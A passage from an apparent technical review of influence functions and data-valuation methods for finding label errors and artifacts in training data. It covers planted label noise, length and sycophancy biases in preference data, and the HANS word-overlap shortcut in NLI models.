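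Their method computes a separate average for each class and keeps the most harmful one, which would be +0.9 for the pair above. This works without knowing the pair's true class. They planted random errors in film reviews, SNLI, pairs of computer programs and a named-entity dataset, and used 50 clean validation examples per class. On SNLI with 20 percent of labels wrong, scoring by class made the flagged examples more likely to be real errors and the results more stable between runs for three of the four influence formulas they tried. The exception was cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients and so discards a useful sign of a wrong label. Changing the number of validation examples per class from 10 to 1,000 made no significant difference.

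*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) tested four ways of combining TracIn's results, including self-influence and class-based scores, on image and tabular data. Self-influence, which uses no validation set, was the most effective at finding uniformly random label errors, and it worked well once more than 10 percent of labels were wrong.

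### Errors that support one another

*Integrated Influence* (2025) offers an explanation for this success. Randomly mislabeled examples have little in common, so the model learns each wrong label from that example alone, which gives the example high self-influence. When errors have a common cause, training on one can also teach the model the wrong labels of the others, which can lower the self-influence of each.

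Suppose a group of examples all belong to one class, but a labeler has given some of them the same wrong label. If the model cannot distinguish the mislabeled examples from the rest, its best prediction gives each label a probability equal to that label's share of the group.

| Share of the group mislabeled | Loss on a mislabeled example | Loss on a correct example |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
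| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |

Above 50 percent, the correct examples look more suspicious than the wrong ones. Self-influence tends to reverse too, because its main component, 1 − p, is then larger for the correct examples.

Myrtakis and colleagues saw a failure that may have a similar cause. In one test, they inserted a cluster of clothing pictures into a set of handwritten digits and gave them all the same randomly chosen class. None of the four scores reliably detected this or the other kinds of planted anomaly. A network can probably learn to label all the clothing pictures as, say, sevens, and after that no single picture stands out.

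Human mistakes also tend to be less random than planted ones. Chong and colleagues added human label errors to SNLI and a set of tweets, and found them harder to detect than synthetic noise. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a large benchmark on tabular and text data, includes both uniform noise and errors made by imperfect automatic labeling rules. Its results confirm that the two behave differently.

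### One-sided errors in digits and chest scans

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, planted errors that all went in one direction, as a biased labeler's might. They used only the fours and nines from MNIST and relabeled 20 percent of the nines, about 1,190 images, as fours, which left about 10 percent of the whole training set mislabeled. They then averaged each training image's influence score over all the test images the model misclassified.

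For one nine that the model misread as a four, the ten most harmful training images were all nines with flipped labels. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the average score, the method flagged almost 90 percent of the images with flipped labels and only 0.4 percent of the others. About 96 percent of the flagged images were therefore mislabeled.

They repeated the experiment on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, training the model to detect fluid around the lungs and changing 20 percent of the positive labels to negative. Scans with flipped labels again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labeled scans than before. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training scans had flipped labels. This is weak evidence by itself. If half of the scans were originally positive, about a tenth of all the labels would be wrong, and ten scans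 picked at random would include at least three wrong ones about 7 percent of the time.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The model may not have learned the complex structure of the X-rays, partly because they reduced the data by dropping uncertain labels and keeping one scan per patient. They also calculated curvature only for the last layer of a network with 11 million parameters. For the digits, they estimated curvature throughout a much smaller network, though they ignored interactions between parameters.

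The first reason could matter a lot even if the influence calculation were exact, because a wrong label stands out when the model is confident about the right one. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.99 for a flipped example and 0.01 for a correct one. At a probability of 0.7, the factors are only 0.7 and 0.3. Some of the seven unflipped scans may also have been truly harmful, since several of the high-scoring scans had odd patterns or artifacts. But the two experiments differed in dataset, network and curvature estimate, so they cannot show which difference mattered most.

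### Planted artifacts in named-entity tagging

The experiments so far give each example one label. In named-entity tagging, a model labels every word of a text as part of the name of a person, place or organization, or as none of these. A single text can therefore contain one bad label and hundreds of good ones.

Jain, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models*, inserted an artifact into news stories so that the model learned to label the next word as a person. They put the same artifact into 10 percent of the validation texts, and the model labeled every word that followed it as a person. They then scored the training data for its influence on these predictions. The most influential text contained the artifact in only 26.3 percent of cases when they scored whole texts, but when they scored individual words, the most influential word was next to the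 artifact every time.

Scoring whole texts can hide the effect of an artifact, because a text's gradient is the sum of the contributions from all its words. Suppose the word after the artifact contributes 5 to the score, and each of the other 199 words contributes a random amount with a typical size of 1. The random contributions typically add up to a total of about 14 in size, which easily hides the 5. The loss on a whole validation text likewise includes many labels unrelated to the artifact. Jain and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the effect of one training word's label on the loss for one validation word.

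Most of the improvement seems to come from the smaller unit rather than from influence itself. A nearest-neighbor search for training words with similar internal representations also recovered the artifact. The influence calculation was rough, since it used only the final layer's parameters and left out the Hessian.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence for using influence estimates rather than training loss. Jain and colleagues started with a corrected version of the same news dataset, which had 105 training documents about soccer. In 20 of these, they relabeled city names within club names from organization to location. They also gave random labels to all the entities in 100 other documents. They randomly picked ten soccer documents as the validation set.

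Influence did slightly worse than simple scores such as training loss at finding the random errors, but far better at finding the mislabeled clubs. The ten validation documents contained the kind of name that the planted errors affected, so errors that raised the loss on those names got high influence scores. Training loss, by contrast, ranks every surprising label highly, whatever the cause. Whole-document scores did almost as well as word-level scores here, perhaps because a soccer report contains several club names whose effects add up.

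### How a clean validation set helps

When researchers plant errors in training data, they know which examples are wrong, which they rarely know for real data. But when these experiments use a validation set, its labels are usually clean, because the researchers corrupt only the training data. Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that correct training labels should reduce the loss on a clean validation set and wrong ones should increase it.

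Clean validation labels make planted errors much easier to find. At a minimum of the training loss, the average training gradient is zero. If the validation set came from the same source and contained the same errors, its average gradient, v, would also be close to zero, apart from the effects of overfitting and chance. With clean validation labels, v differs from zero largely because of the planted errors, so its direction reflects the harm they did to the model.

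Suppose the same mistake appears in a tenth of a group's training labels and a tenth of its validation labels. The model learns to give the true label a probability of 0.9. At that probability, the slopes of the validation loss from the correct and wrong labels cancel, so the group's validation examples provide no evidence against its wrong training labels.

The digit experiment would also have gone differently if the same biased labeler had labeled the test images. About a fifth of the test nines would have been labeled as fours. Whenever the model correctly classified one of them as a nine, that prediction would have counted as a mistake, and the flipped training nines would have looked helpful for correcting it.

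High detection rates in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that influence estimates can find artifacts shared by the training and validation data. The soccer experiment is closer to that problem because its errors followed a pattern, but its validation documents had correct labels and came from the one topic where the pattern appeared. Other researchers have planted biases toward long or flattering answers in preference data, or hid toxic posts in a training set, and their results also depend on which validation examples they choose.

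## Experiments that change the validation set

Researchers can test directly how much the validation set matters by keeping the training data and model fixed, scoring the training examples against several validation sets, and comparing the rankings. Min and colleagues did this with preference data, where each example is a pair of chatbot answers labeled to show which one a person preferred. A reward model learns from these pairs to score answers. Developers then train a chatbot to earn high scores, so a bias in the labels can end up in the chatbot.

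### Long and flattering answers

Min and colleagues planted a bias toward long answers in 15,000 pairs from a public dataset released by Anthropic. They made the longer answer the preferred one in a fifth of the pairs, which reversed 6.56 percent of all the labels. For a second experiment, two language models rated how sycophantic (flattering or overly agreeable) each answer was on a five-point scale. Min and colleagues reversed 4.17 percent of the labels in favor of the more sycophantic answer, choosing only pairs whose ratings differed by less than 1.5 points. They trained a reward model on each dataset, starting from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama-3-8B.

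They matched the validation set to the bias they were looking for. For length, they used the Concise set, 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. For sycophancy, they used 171 pairs in which the preferred answer was the less sycophantic one. The influence scores had an AUC of 0.800 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy. The best of four simpler scores, the reward model's confidence in the recorded label, had AUCs of 0.616 and 0.585. This score gives the same ranking as training loss.

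Even with an AUC of 0.8, a reviewer would still have a lot to read. A cutoff low enough to catch 80 percent of the reversed length labels also flags 34 percent of the other pairs. The reviewer would have to read about 5,500 pairs, and only one in seven would have a reversed label. For sycophancy, the reviewer would have to read about 7,800 pairs, and only one in sixteen would have a reversed label. However, some of the other flagged pairs may have had bad labels before the experiment began.

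To look for such labels, Min and colleagues repeated the procedure on the original data. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, compared the answers without seeing the recorded labels. They disagreed with the label for 47 of the 100 pairs ranked most harmful using the Concise set, against 13 of 100 random pairs. With the sycophancy set, the figures were 55 and 33, a much smaller improvement over random selection.

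### Turning the ranking upside down

Min and colleagues also scored the same training data against the Verbose set, 3,492 validation pairs in which the longer answer had won. The AUC for finding reversed length labels fell to 0.202, almost exactly what reversing the Concise ranking would give.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the reward for an answer is w times its length plus a term for everything else. For one pair, let p be the probability the model gives to the recorded preference, and let d be the length of the preferred answer minus the length of the other. The slope of the loss as w increases is then

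−(1 − p) × d.

A larger w raises the loss on the Concise set, where d is always negative, and lowers it on the Verbose set, where d is always positive. A training pair in which the longer answer won pushes w up, so it tends to look harmful when measured on the Concise set and helpful when measured on the Verbose set, whether its label is right or wrong.

The Concise set therefore has its own length bias, opposite to the planted one. It will also tend to make a training pair look harmful when the longer answer won because it was better, which may explain some of the false alarms.

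The full validation set, which combines the two, detected the reversed labels less well than the Concise set but still reasonably well. It probably worked because its labels favored long answers less often than the corrupted training labels did, even though the longer answer won in 57 percent of its pairs. Training fits w to the training labels, so the average validation gradient would favor a smaller w.

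Min and colleagues also reversed the labels of the pairs with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model. The last column below is the average of their two accuracy figures, weighted by the sizes of the sets.

| Training data | Accuracy on Concise | Accuracy on Verbose | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| After reversing the top 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
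| After reversing the top 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| After reversing the top 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

Accuracy on the Concise set rose by 14 points, but the same pairs had been used to choose which labels to reverse, and accuracy on the Verbose set fell by 7 points. Combined accuracy rose by about two points and never reached 50 percent, the accuracy expected from random guessing. The model trained on the original labels was also below that level. The procedure clearly made the reward model favor shorter answers, but these figures give little reason to think it became better at judging answers.

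A validation set can also represent one person's priorities. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave an expert 432 validation pairs and a non-expert 8,218 training pairs. Each labeler rated answers by a weighted sum of four scores, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The expert put a negative weight on verbosity and the non-expert a positive one. The researchers used influence scores to split the non-expert's pairs into a more harmful half and a more helpful half, then used a linear classifier to find new weights that separated the halves. With these weights, the non-expert's agreement with the expert, initially about 73 percent, improved by 15.8 percent. The task was easier than a real one because both labelers used the same four scores for every answer and could differ only in the weights.

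### How many examples, and from where

Small validation sets were enough in these experiments. The AUC stopped improving after about 50 validation pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

An older method gave similar results. In *Data Valuation using Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Arık and Pfister (2019) trained a second network alongside the main model to set each training example's probability of being used. They rewarded this network when the main model's validation loss fell. When 20 percent of the training examples had random labels, the method found the corrupted ones reasonably well using 100 to 400 clean validation examples. On Adult, one of the three datasets tested, 10 were enough. In later tests with planted label errors, Nguyen et al. and Ye et al. also found that the size of the validation set made little difference.

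In all these tests, most of the validation examples were relevant to the planted errors. Every pair in the Concise set favors a short answer, and any correctly labeled image can help expose random label errors in its class. But examples that break an artifact may be rare. If one in 50 random validation examples breaks an artifact, a random set of 50 has a 36 percent chance of containing none. Collecting 100 such examples would require drawing about 5,000 at random or writing 100 for the purpose.

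The source of the validation examples can matter more than their number. Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with 145 pairs from another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, again choosing pairs in which the shorter answer was better. The AUC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.620, about the same as with the reward model's confidence, which uses no validation set. Size can't explain the drop, because 50 pairs from the original dataset had been enough. The original prompts are mostly simple questions, while those in HelpSteer2 come from real ChatGPT users and range from a single keyword to complex instructions. The HelpSteer2 answers also came from a newer model.

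Sometimes the user wants a validation set from a different source than the training data. Yoon and colleagues trained a spam filter on emails and used text messages as the validation set. Accuracy on text messages rose from 68.4 percent with ordinary training to 90.3 percent when they used their method to decide how to use the emails. An email with a low value in this setting may have the right label but be a poor guide to text messages, so a reviewer who searched the low-valued emails for mistakes could waste a lot of time.

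### Noise in the validation inputs

A validation set can also have noisy inputs. Shen and colleagues added random noise to the inputs, as a data owner might do to protect privacy, and left the labels unchanged. They scored training examples with Shapley values, where a high value means the example is helpful. They used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each point by a vote among the five closest training points, and exact Shapley values take little compute for this classifier.

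As noise on the validation points increased, the training examples' values moved closer to zero and fewer were positive. The noise changed which training points were closest to each validation point, so credit went to different examples. The effect depended on where the validation point was. Near the boundary between two classes, a small movement can give the point neighbors with the other label. Positive and negative contributions then partly cancel, and the spread of the values narrows. Away from the boundary, the prediction stays the same and the spread hardly changes, but credit becomes less concentrated. Noise on these points accounted for most of the loss of positive values. In a test with two validation points, about 700 training examples lost their positive value when both points were far from the boundary, compared with about 500 and 300 for the other combinations.

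Shen and colleagues propose a correction that handles boundary validation points separately from the others. It first averages each training example's values within each group, then stretches each set of averages until its spread matches the spread under clean validation data. Next, it combines the two sets, weighting each by the number of points in its group. Finally, it adds the same constant to every value so that the share of positive values also matches the clean case. On one synthetic and six real datasets, this brought the spread and the share of positive values much closer to the clean results.

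The correction requires the spread and positive share that clean validation data would have given. Shen and colleagues had the clean data because they had added the noise themselves. Someone else with clean data could validate with it directly, so anyone who needed the correction would have to estimate both numbers.

It is also unclear whether the correction would help a reviewer find bad data. Adding a constant to every value, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction can change the ranking only by giving boundary points more or less weight relative to the others. The experiments measured how well the correction restored the distribution of values, which matters for pricing data, but did not test whether it helps find errors.

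### Small groups and preprocessing

A validation set can also disadvantage examples from small groups. If 91 percent of the validation examples belong to one class, a training example that helps only the other class can improve performance on at most 9 percent of the set.

Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, found a similar pattern in a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3 percent of which had succeeded while the rest had crashed. Two versions of Data Shapley gave the crashed simulations lower values. Across nine tabular datasets, removing the 20 percent of examples with the lowest values usually made the classes less balanced. In a German credit dataset, these removals also tended to reduce the share of women. A version of the Shapley value that separates an example's effect on its own class from its effect on other classes gave successful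 and crashed simulations similar values, but it could still undervalue groups not defined by class.

Naggita and LaChance also tested whether the handling of missing entries affects the rankings. They deleted between 1 and 30 percent of the entries in each dataset and tried 12 common remedies, such as inserting the column's average or dropping the column. The rankings changed with the remedy for all four valuation methods they tested. In one comparison on survey data about contraception, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two remedies was 0.32, which means that about a third of all pairs of records swapped order. Some of this difference may be chance, since both rankings were estimated from random orderings of the data.

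These experiments did not vary the makeup of the validation set, so they can't show how much of the undervaluation a more balanced set would prevent. They still give reviewers a reason to check which groups the low-valued examples come from before deleting any.

### Rankings that barely respond

A ranking can also depend too little on the validation set. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) studied methods that choose training data for a particular skill rather than look for errors. For each of five target exams or benchmarks, a method received 50 reference problems with solutions as its validation set and picked 10,000 training examples from 93,733 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either.

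| Method | Average overlap between targets | Approximate number shared, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.64 | 7,800 |
| GIST | 0.52 | 6,800 |
| TSDS | 0.42 | 5,900 |
| RDS+ | 0.19 | 3,200 |
| DeGMatch | 0.15 | 2,600 |
| TAROT | 0.11 | 2,000 |
| Random choice | 0.056 | 1,100 |

LESS, GIST, TAROT and Lee and colleagues' DeGMatch all use gradients, so using gradients doesn't by itself make a method insensitive to its target. A high overlap could also be reasonable, because the same solutions may help with several mathematics exams.

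A further test makes that explanation less convincing for simple gradient matching. Lee and colleagues replaced the reference solutions for one exam, the AIME, with unrelated ones of similar length and loss. If the method's ranking depended on what the AIME requires, it should have changed a lot, but the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.86.

This seems to happen because a few directions dominate the gradients. Among the 30,000 candidates most relevant to each target, 50 directions accounted for 86.7 to 89.4 percent of the variation. A gradient's position along the first direction was closely related to its size, and its position along the second was closely related to the length of the solution.

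A small calculation shows how this can hide the target. Suppose each candidate's gradient has two independent parts, a length part with a standard deviation of 3 and a topic part with a standard deviation of 1. Two validation sets both have a length part of 3, but their topic parts are +1 and −1, so they call for opposite topics. The dot products are

3 × length + topic and 3 × length − topic.

The length term has a variance of 81 and the topic term a variance of 1, so the two sets of scores have a correlation of 80/82, or 0.98. Without the length term, the correlation would be −1.

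When Lee and colleagues subtracted the average gradient and removed the 50 dominant directions, the correlation with the unrelated solutions fell from 0.86 to 0.28. Removing 50 random directions instead left it at about 0.87, and adjusting for length, loss and gradient size left it at 0.70 to 0.79. The benefit for the trained model is less certain, because removing the dominant directions raised the average score on three exams from 34.0 to 34.8, a gain about as large as the sampling error.

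The problem may be milder for short texts such as NLI pairs. The average direction shared by all the gradients accounted for 44 percent of their squared size in long solutions but 1.6 percent in short instruction data. When Lee and colleagues cut the long solutions to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share fell to 3 percent.

The inverse Hessian should also help in principle. It gives less weight to directions in which the training loss curves steeply, which tend to be the directions in which gradients vary most. Strong damping would undo much of this benefit. LESS and GIST don't use the inverse Hessian. TAROT, which had the lowest overlap, evens out the variation across directions in a similar way.

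Anyone using influence scores to look for an artifact could adapt the test with unrelated solutions by adding a second validation set, unrelated to the artifact but with examples of similar length and loss. If the same training examples rank highest for both sets, the ranking provides little information about the artifact.

### Comparing distributions

Some methods avoid depending on a particular model by comparing the training data directly with the validation set. *LAVA* (Just and Kang, 2023) calculates the distance between the two sets as the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, counting differences in both inputs and labels. A training example looks suspicious if giving it more weight would increase this distance. Just and Kang report better detection of low-quality data than earlier methods, in a small fraction of the computing time. But the method still measures quality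 by similarity to the validation set, so if both sets contain the same artifact, training examples with that artifact will match the validation set well.

The labels in the two sets also have to mean the same thing. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, studied training labels that name a class the image does *not* belong to, such as "not a truck", which are easier to collect than ordinary labels. A label is wrong if it names the true class. The validation set has ordinary labels, so "truck" there means a truck. Suppose there are M equally common classes, a share η of the training labels are wrong, and the correct ones name the other classes at random. Mai and colleagues show that the part of the cost that depends on labels then has an effective weight proportional to

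(Mη − 1) / (M − 1).

With ten classes, this is +0.17 when 25 percent of the labels are wrong, zero at 10 percent and −0.06 at 5 percent. Below 10 percent, the score is therefore reversed and can rank wrong labels as the most trustworthy. In an experiment with ten classes of photographs, its AUC crossed 0.5 at exactly 10 percent. The reversal is easy to miss because researchers often plant wrong labels at a high rate, while people who give such labels usually make fewer mistakes. A milder version could arise in ordinary data if the validation and training sets were labeled by people following different guidelines.

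Mai and colleagues' corrected method uses the validation set to work out the most likely class for each training image, then flags the image if its label names that class. It reached an AUC above 0.95, but an ordinary classifier fitted to the validation set did equally well, so the transport calculation adds little to detection. The method needs a clean reference set and a good numerical description of each image.

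### Doing without a validation set

*Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation* (2022) gives three good reasons to want a method that needs no validation set: buyers and sellers of data may not agree on one, any particular set may represent the task poorly, and dishonest sellers could tailor their data to it.

Out-of-bag values are one alternative. The user trains many models, each on a random sample of the training data, and scores every example by how well the models that did not train on it predict its label. This can work well for scattered label errors. *LossVal* (2024) compares out-of-bag values with Data Banzhaf, a relative of Data Shapley that, as *Data Distribution Valuation* (2024) notes, depends on validation accuracy. In tests with noisy labels, where higher scores are better, out-of-bag values scored 0.364 against 0.195 for Data Banzhaf on one dataset and 0.316 against 0.133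 on another. On a third, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.191 for out-of-bag values and 0.196 for Data Banzhaf.

For a shared artifact, however, out-of-bag values would rank the wrong examples lowest. Suppose 90 percent of the NLI pairs with "not" in the hypothesis are contradictions, and the models have learned to rely on the word. They will correctly label new pairs that fit the artifact but mislabel most of those that break it, so the pairs that break it will receive the lowest values. Deleting them would remove the only examples that teach the model not to rely on "not". Mai and colleagues found a similar weakness with their "not a truck" labels, where out-of-bag values could rate wrong labels highly.

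Another approach values a dataset by the volume its inputs span, so more varied data scores higher. A score calculated from the inputs alone cannot help find wrong labels, because changing a label does not change the score. *Fundamentals of Task-Agnostic Data Valuation* also argues that diversity may not be enough to determine a dataset's value.

Using the training data as its own validation set gives no information at the end of training, because the average training gradient is zero at the minimum, which makes every influence score zero. Before the minimum, the average gradient of a training batch is not zero, and a user could multiply it by each example's gradient, as TracIn does with a validation gradient. But the result depends on when the user does this. In the earlier example, the four measurements are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the 10 is a typing error. If the model's estimate starts at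 0, all four measurements pull it upward, and the 10 pulls hardest, so it looks like the most helpful. If the estimate starts at 6, the average gradient pulls it down toward 4, and the 10 is the only measurement that looks harmful.

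## Studies of artifacts in existing datasets

Artifacts also arise without anyone planting them, so researchers have no list of bad examples to check a ranking against. Most work on this problem concerns MNLI and one shortcut, in which a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut by filling sentence templates from a fixed vocabulary. One template produces pairs such as the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor." The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. In other templates, the hypothesis copies an unbroken run of words from the premise (from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced") or a complete clause (from "If the artist slept,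 the actor ran" to "The artist slept").

For each of these three versions of the shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. A model that always followed the shortcut would get half of them right.

Four models trained on MNLI came close to labeling every HANS pair as entailment. They got nearly all the entailment pairs right, but usually fewer than 10 percent of the others. BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 84 percent on MNLI but 0 percent on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI and got 76 percent of its pairs right, but they did about equally well on both labels, so a shortcut that favors entailment can't explain their mistakes.

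Errors caused by the overlap shortcut barely affect results on MNLI's own validation set. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs with full overlap that are labeled entailment and only 261 that are not, so a model that follows the shortcut is right on 89 percent of them. The 261 exceptions are about one in 1,500 of all the training pairs. At that rate, a validation set the size of MNLI's (9,815 pairs) would contain six or seven. Getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and these pairs would have little weight in an average influence score.

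A model may not learn much even from those exceptions. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the one about overlap. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, which suggests that the main problem was in the data.

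In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on MNLI again and got about 52 percent on HANS, close to the 50 percent that always answering "entailment" would get. RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining, reached 74 percent after the same training. How much a model relies on overlap therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and we can't infer from these results or the 2019 scores how much current large models rely on it.

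### Overlap among the influential examples

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) asked whether influence estimates could reveal this reliance in a single prediction. They trained BERT on 10,000 random MNLI pairs, merging "neutral" and "contradiction" into one "non-entailment" label. They took 30 HANS pairs, covering all the templates, and used each as its own validation set.

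For each HANS pair, they measured loss against the label the model had predicted, whether or not it was correct. Han and colleagues reversed the usual sign of the influence scores and rescaled them to have a standard deviation of 1. They plotted each training pair's score, s, against the overlap between its premise and hypothesis, and fitted a quadratic:

overlap ≈ a + b·s + c·s².

They used a quadratic because an artifact should show up at both ends of the ranking. If the model relies on overlap, high-overlap training pairs labeled "entailment" should strongly support an entailment prediction, and those labeled "non-entailment" should strongly oppose it. Both kinds raise c, and squaring means the sign convention doesn't matter.

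The quadratic coefficient c was 0.0037 for one HANS pair, compared with 0.0007 for a typical MNLI pair. It averaged 0.0033 for HANS and 0.00065 for 50 MNLI pairs. If overlap is a fraction between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 0.0037 adds 0.37 to the expected overlap of a training example ten standard deviations from the mean, but only about 0.015 for an example two standard deviations away. The pattern therefore comes mostly from a few extreme examples.

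It is less clear that c measures reliance. On HANS, c averaged 0.00328 for pairs where the model predicted entailment and 0.00330 where it predicted non-entailment. Han and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes the overlap when it predicts non-entailment. But if c is the same whether or not the model gives the shortcut's answer, it may mainly reflect resemblance. Every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and training pairs with the same property may produce similar gradients whatever the model predicts. That would also explain the low value for ordinary MNLI pairs, which usually have less overlap.

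In another test, Han and colleagues took the HANS pairs labeled "entailment" and negated each hypothesis, so that "The lawyers saw the professor" became "The lawyers did not see the professor." The resulting pairs contain two artifacts that suggest opposite labels, overlap for entailment and negation for non-entailment.

| Feature of the training pairs | Average c, original hypothesis | Average c, negated hypothesis |
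|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.00305 | 0.00053 |
| Negation | −0.00113 | 0.00027 |

Negation went from rare among the most influential examples to slightly more common there, and the effect of overlap fell by more than 80 percent. Both changes are in the direction one would expect if the model had switched from relying on overlap to relying on negation. But the edit also reduces overlap directly, because "did", "not" and "see" don't appear in the premise.

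Han and colleagues warn that finding an artifact among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model exploited it. They recommend this check as a first step. Stronger evidence would come from changing the artifact in the input without changing the correct answer, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Similarity search

If influential examples mostly resemble the validation example, a plain similarity search might find them with much less computation. Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, using BERT and 10,000 MNLI pairs. For HANS pairs that the model had wrongly labeled "entailment", they retrieved the ten training pairs that each method ranked most important and measured the average word overlap within these pairs.

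| Method | Average overlap in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Similarity in a general-purpose sentence model | 0.39–0.41 |
| Ordinary influence scores | 0.44 |
| Influence scores adjusted for gradient size | 0.56 |
| Similarity in the trained NLI model (cosine or distance) | 0.56–0.57 |

Ordinary influence scores did little better than random choice. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the same high-loss training examples dominated these rankings for every validation example. Dividing by the size of the gradients fixed much of this problem, and using the Hessian made little difference.

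This result weakens the word "necessary" in Han and colleagues' warning. Overlap had probably caused many of these mistakes, yet it barely showed up in the top ten examples by ordinary influence. An artifact that drives a prediction should show up in the true influence of the training examples, but a rough estimate can miss it. The two studies also looked for different things, because the quadratic uses both ends of the ranking and the top ten uses only one. The influence scores in this comparison used only the network's last layer.

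Similarity search found high-overlap pairs only when it used the internal representations of the model trained on MNLI, so that model must have learned to represent overlap, or something closely related to it. Surface resemblance alone would probably have shown up in the general-purpose sentence model too.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also removed the top-ranked training examples for 50 MNLI predictions and retrained. Removing 50 examples lowered the probability of the original prediction by about 0.04 with influence scores, no more than with random removal, and by 0.09 to 0.11 with similarity search. Removing 500 examples lowered it by 0.41 with influence scores and by 0.27 to 0.31 with similarity search. Similarity search was much faster, taking less than a ten-thousandth of a second per prediction, while influence over BERT's top five layers took about five minutes. But similarity has no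 sign, so it can't separate harmful examples from helpful ones.

### Highlighting words in the training examples

A reviewer given a list of influential sentence pairs must still work out what they have in common. Training-feature attribution is meant to help by highlighting the words that make each training example influential. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method and compared it with two older approaches: showing whole influential examples, and highlighting words in the input that the model is classifying.

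The method starts with the influence of one training example on one prediction. One version calculates the gradient of the influence score with respect to the numbers that the language model uses to represent each word, which estimates how much a small change to those numbers would alter the example's influence. A reviewer can then read the examples with their top words highlighted, or have a program take the top word from each of the most and least influential examples and count which words recur. Another version trains a simple classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential by their words, then lists the words with the highest weights.

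Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried this on film reviews, where the task is to judge whether a review is positive. Some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", which reveals the answer. To check that the model used the ratings, they replaced each rating r with 10 − r, which changed 34 percent of the predictions. They then took 100 reviews that contained a rating and counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words. It did for 48 to 99 percent of reviews with training-feature attribution, depending on the version, and for 64 or 78 percent when they highlighted words in the review itself, depending on how they calculated the highlights. Using whole influential examples, with every word counted equally, never put a rating in the top five.

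On HANS, they checked whether the top highlighted word in a training pair appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis, as it should if overlap made the pair influential. It did 72 to 81 percent of the time when similarity search chose the training pairs, but only 38 to 40 percent when an adjusted influence score chose them. The figure for a random word was 17 percent. The highlighting worked best without influence estimates. The test also doesn't show that a person would notice the pattern, since a reader might think nothing of a single highlighted word that both sentences share.

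In both tests, every validation example contained the artifact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this dependence on a "good" validation set the biggest caveat to their approach and suggest that annotators might be able to write such sets.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering an artifact

The overlap and rating experiments all confirmed something researchers already suspected. They knew which feature to measure and had examples that contained it. A reviewer with a new dataset may not know what to measure or have such examples. Model developers interviewed for *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) named artifacts in the training data as the most frequent cause of bad performance, but knowing that a dataset probably contains some artifact is much less helpful than knowing which one to look for.

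Pezeshkpour and colleagues came closer to discovery with a dataset of tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Earlier work had found that hate speech classifiers tend to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. The team looked for unknown causes, using a random split of the data. They read the influential examples for misclassified tweets and noticed nothing wrong. Counting the highlighted words in those examples worked better and produced a list including "@", "!", "you", "is", "white" and "trash". Hiding "you" changed 14 percent of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and hiding "white" changed 33 percent, compared with 2 percent for a random word.

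A model's mistakes on ordinary held-out data can be enough to expose some artifacts, without a hand-built challenge set. But highlighting words in the misclassified tweets also turned up suspicious punctuation and common words, without any influence calculation. Some words on the list may also be legitimate evidence, since "white trash" is an insult.

They also read the influential examples for a model answering yes-or-no questions, and noticed that it drew on training questions with the same form, such as "Is X the same as Y?" To check this, they changed the question to "Is X different from Y?" Every answer should have reversed, but only 23 percent did.

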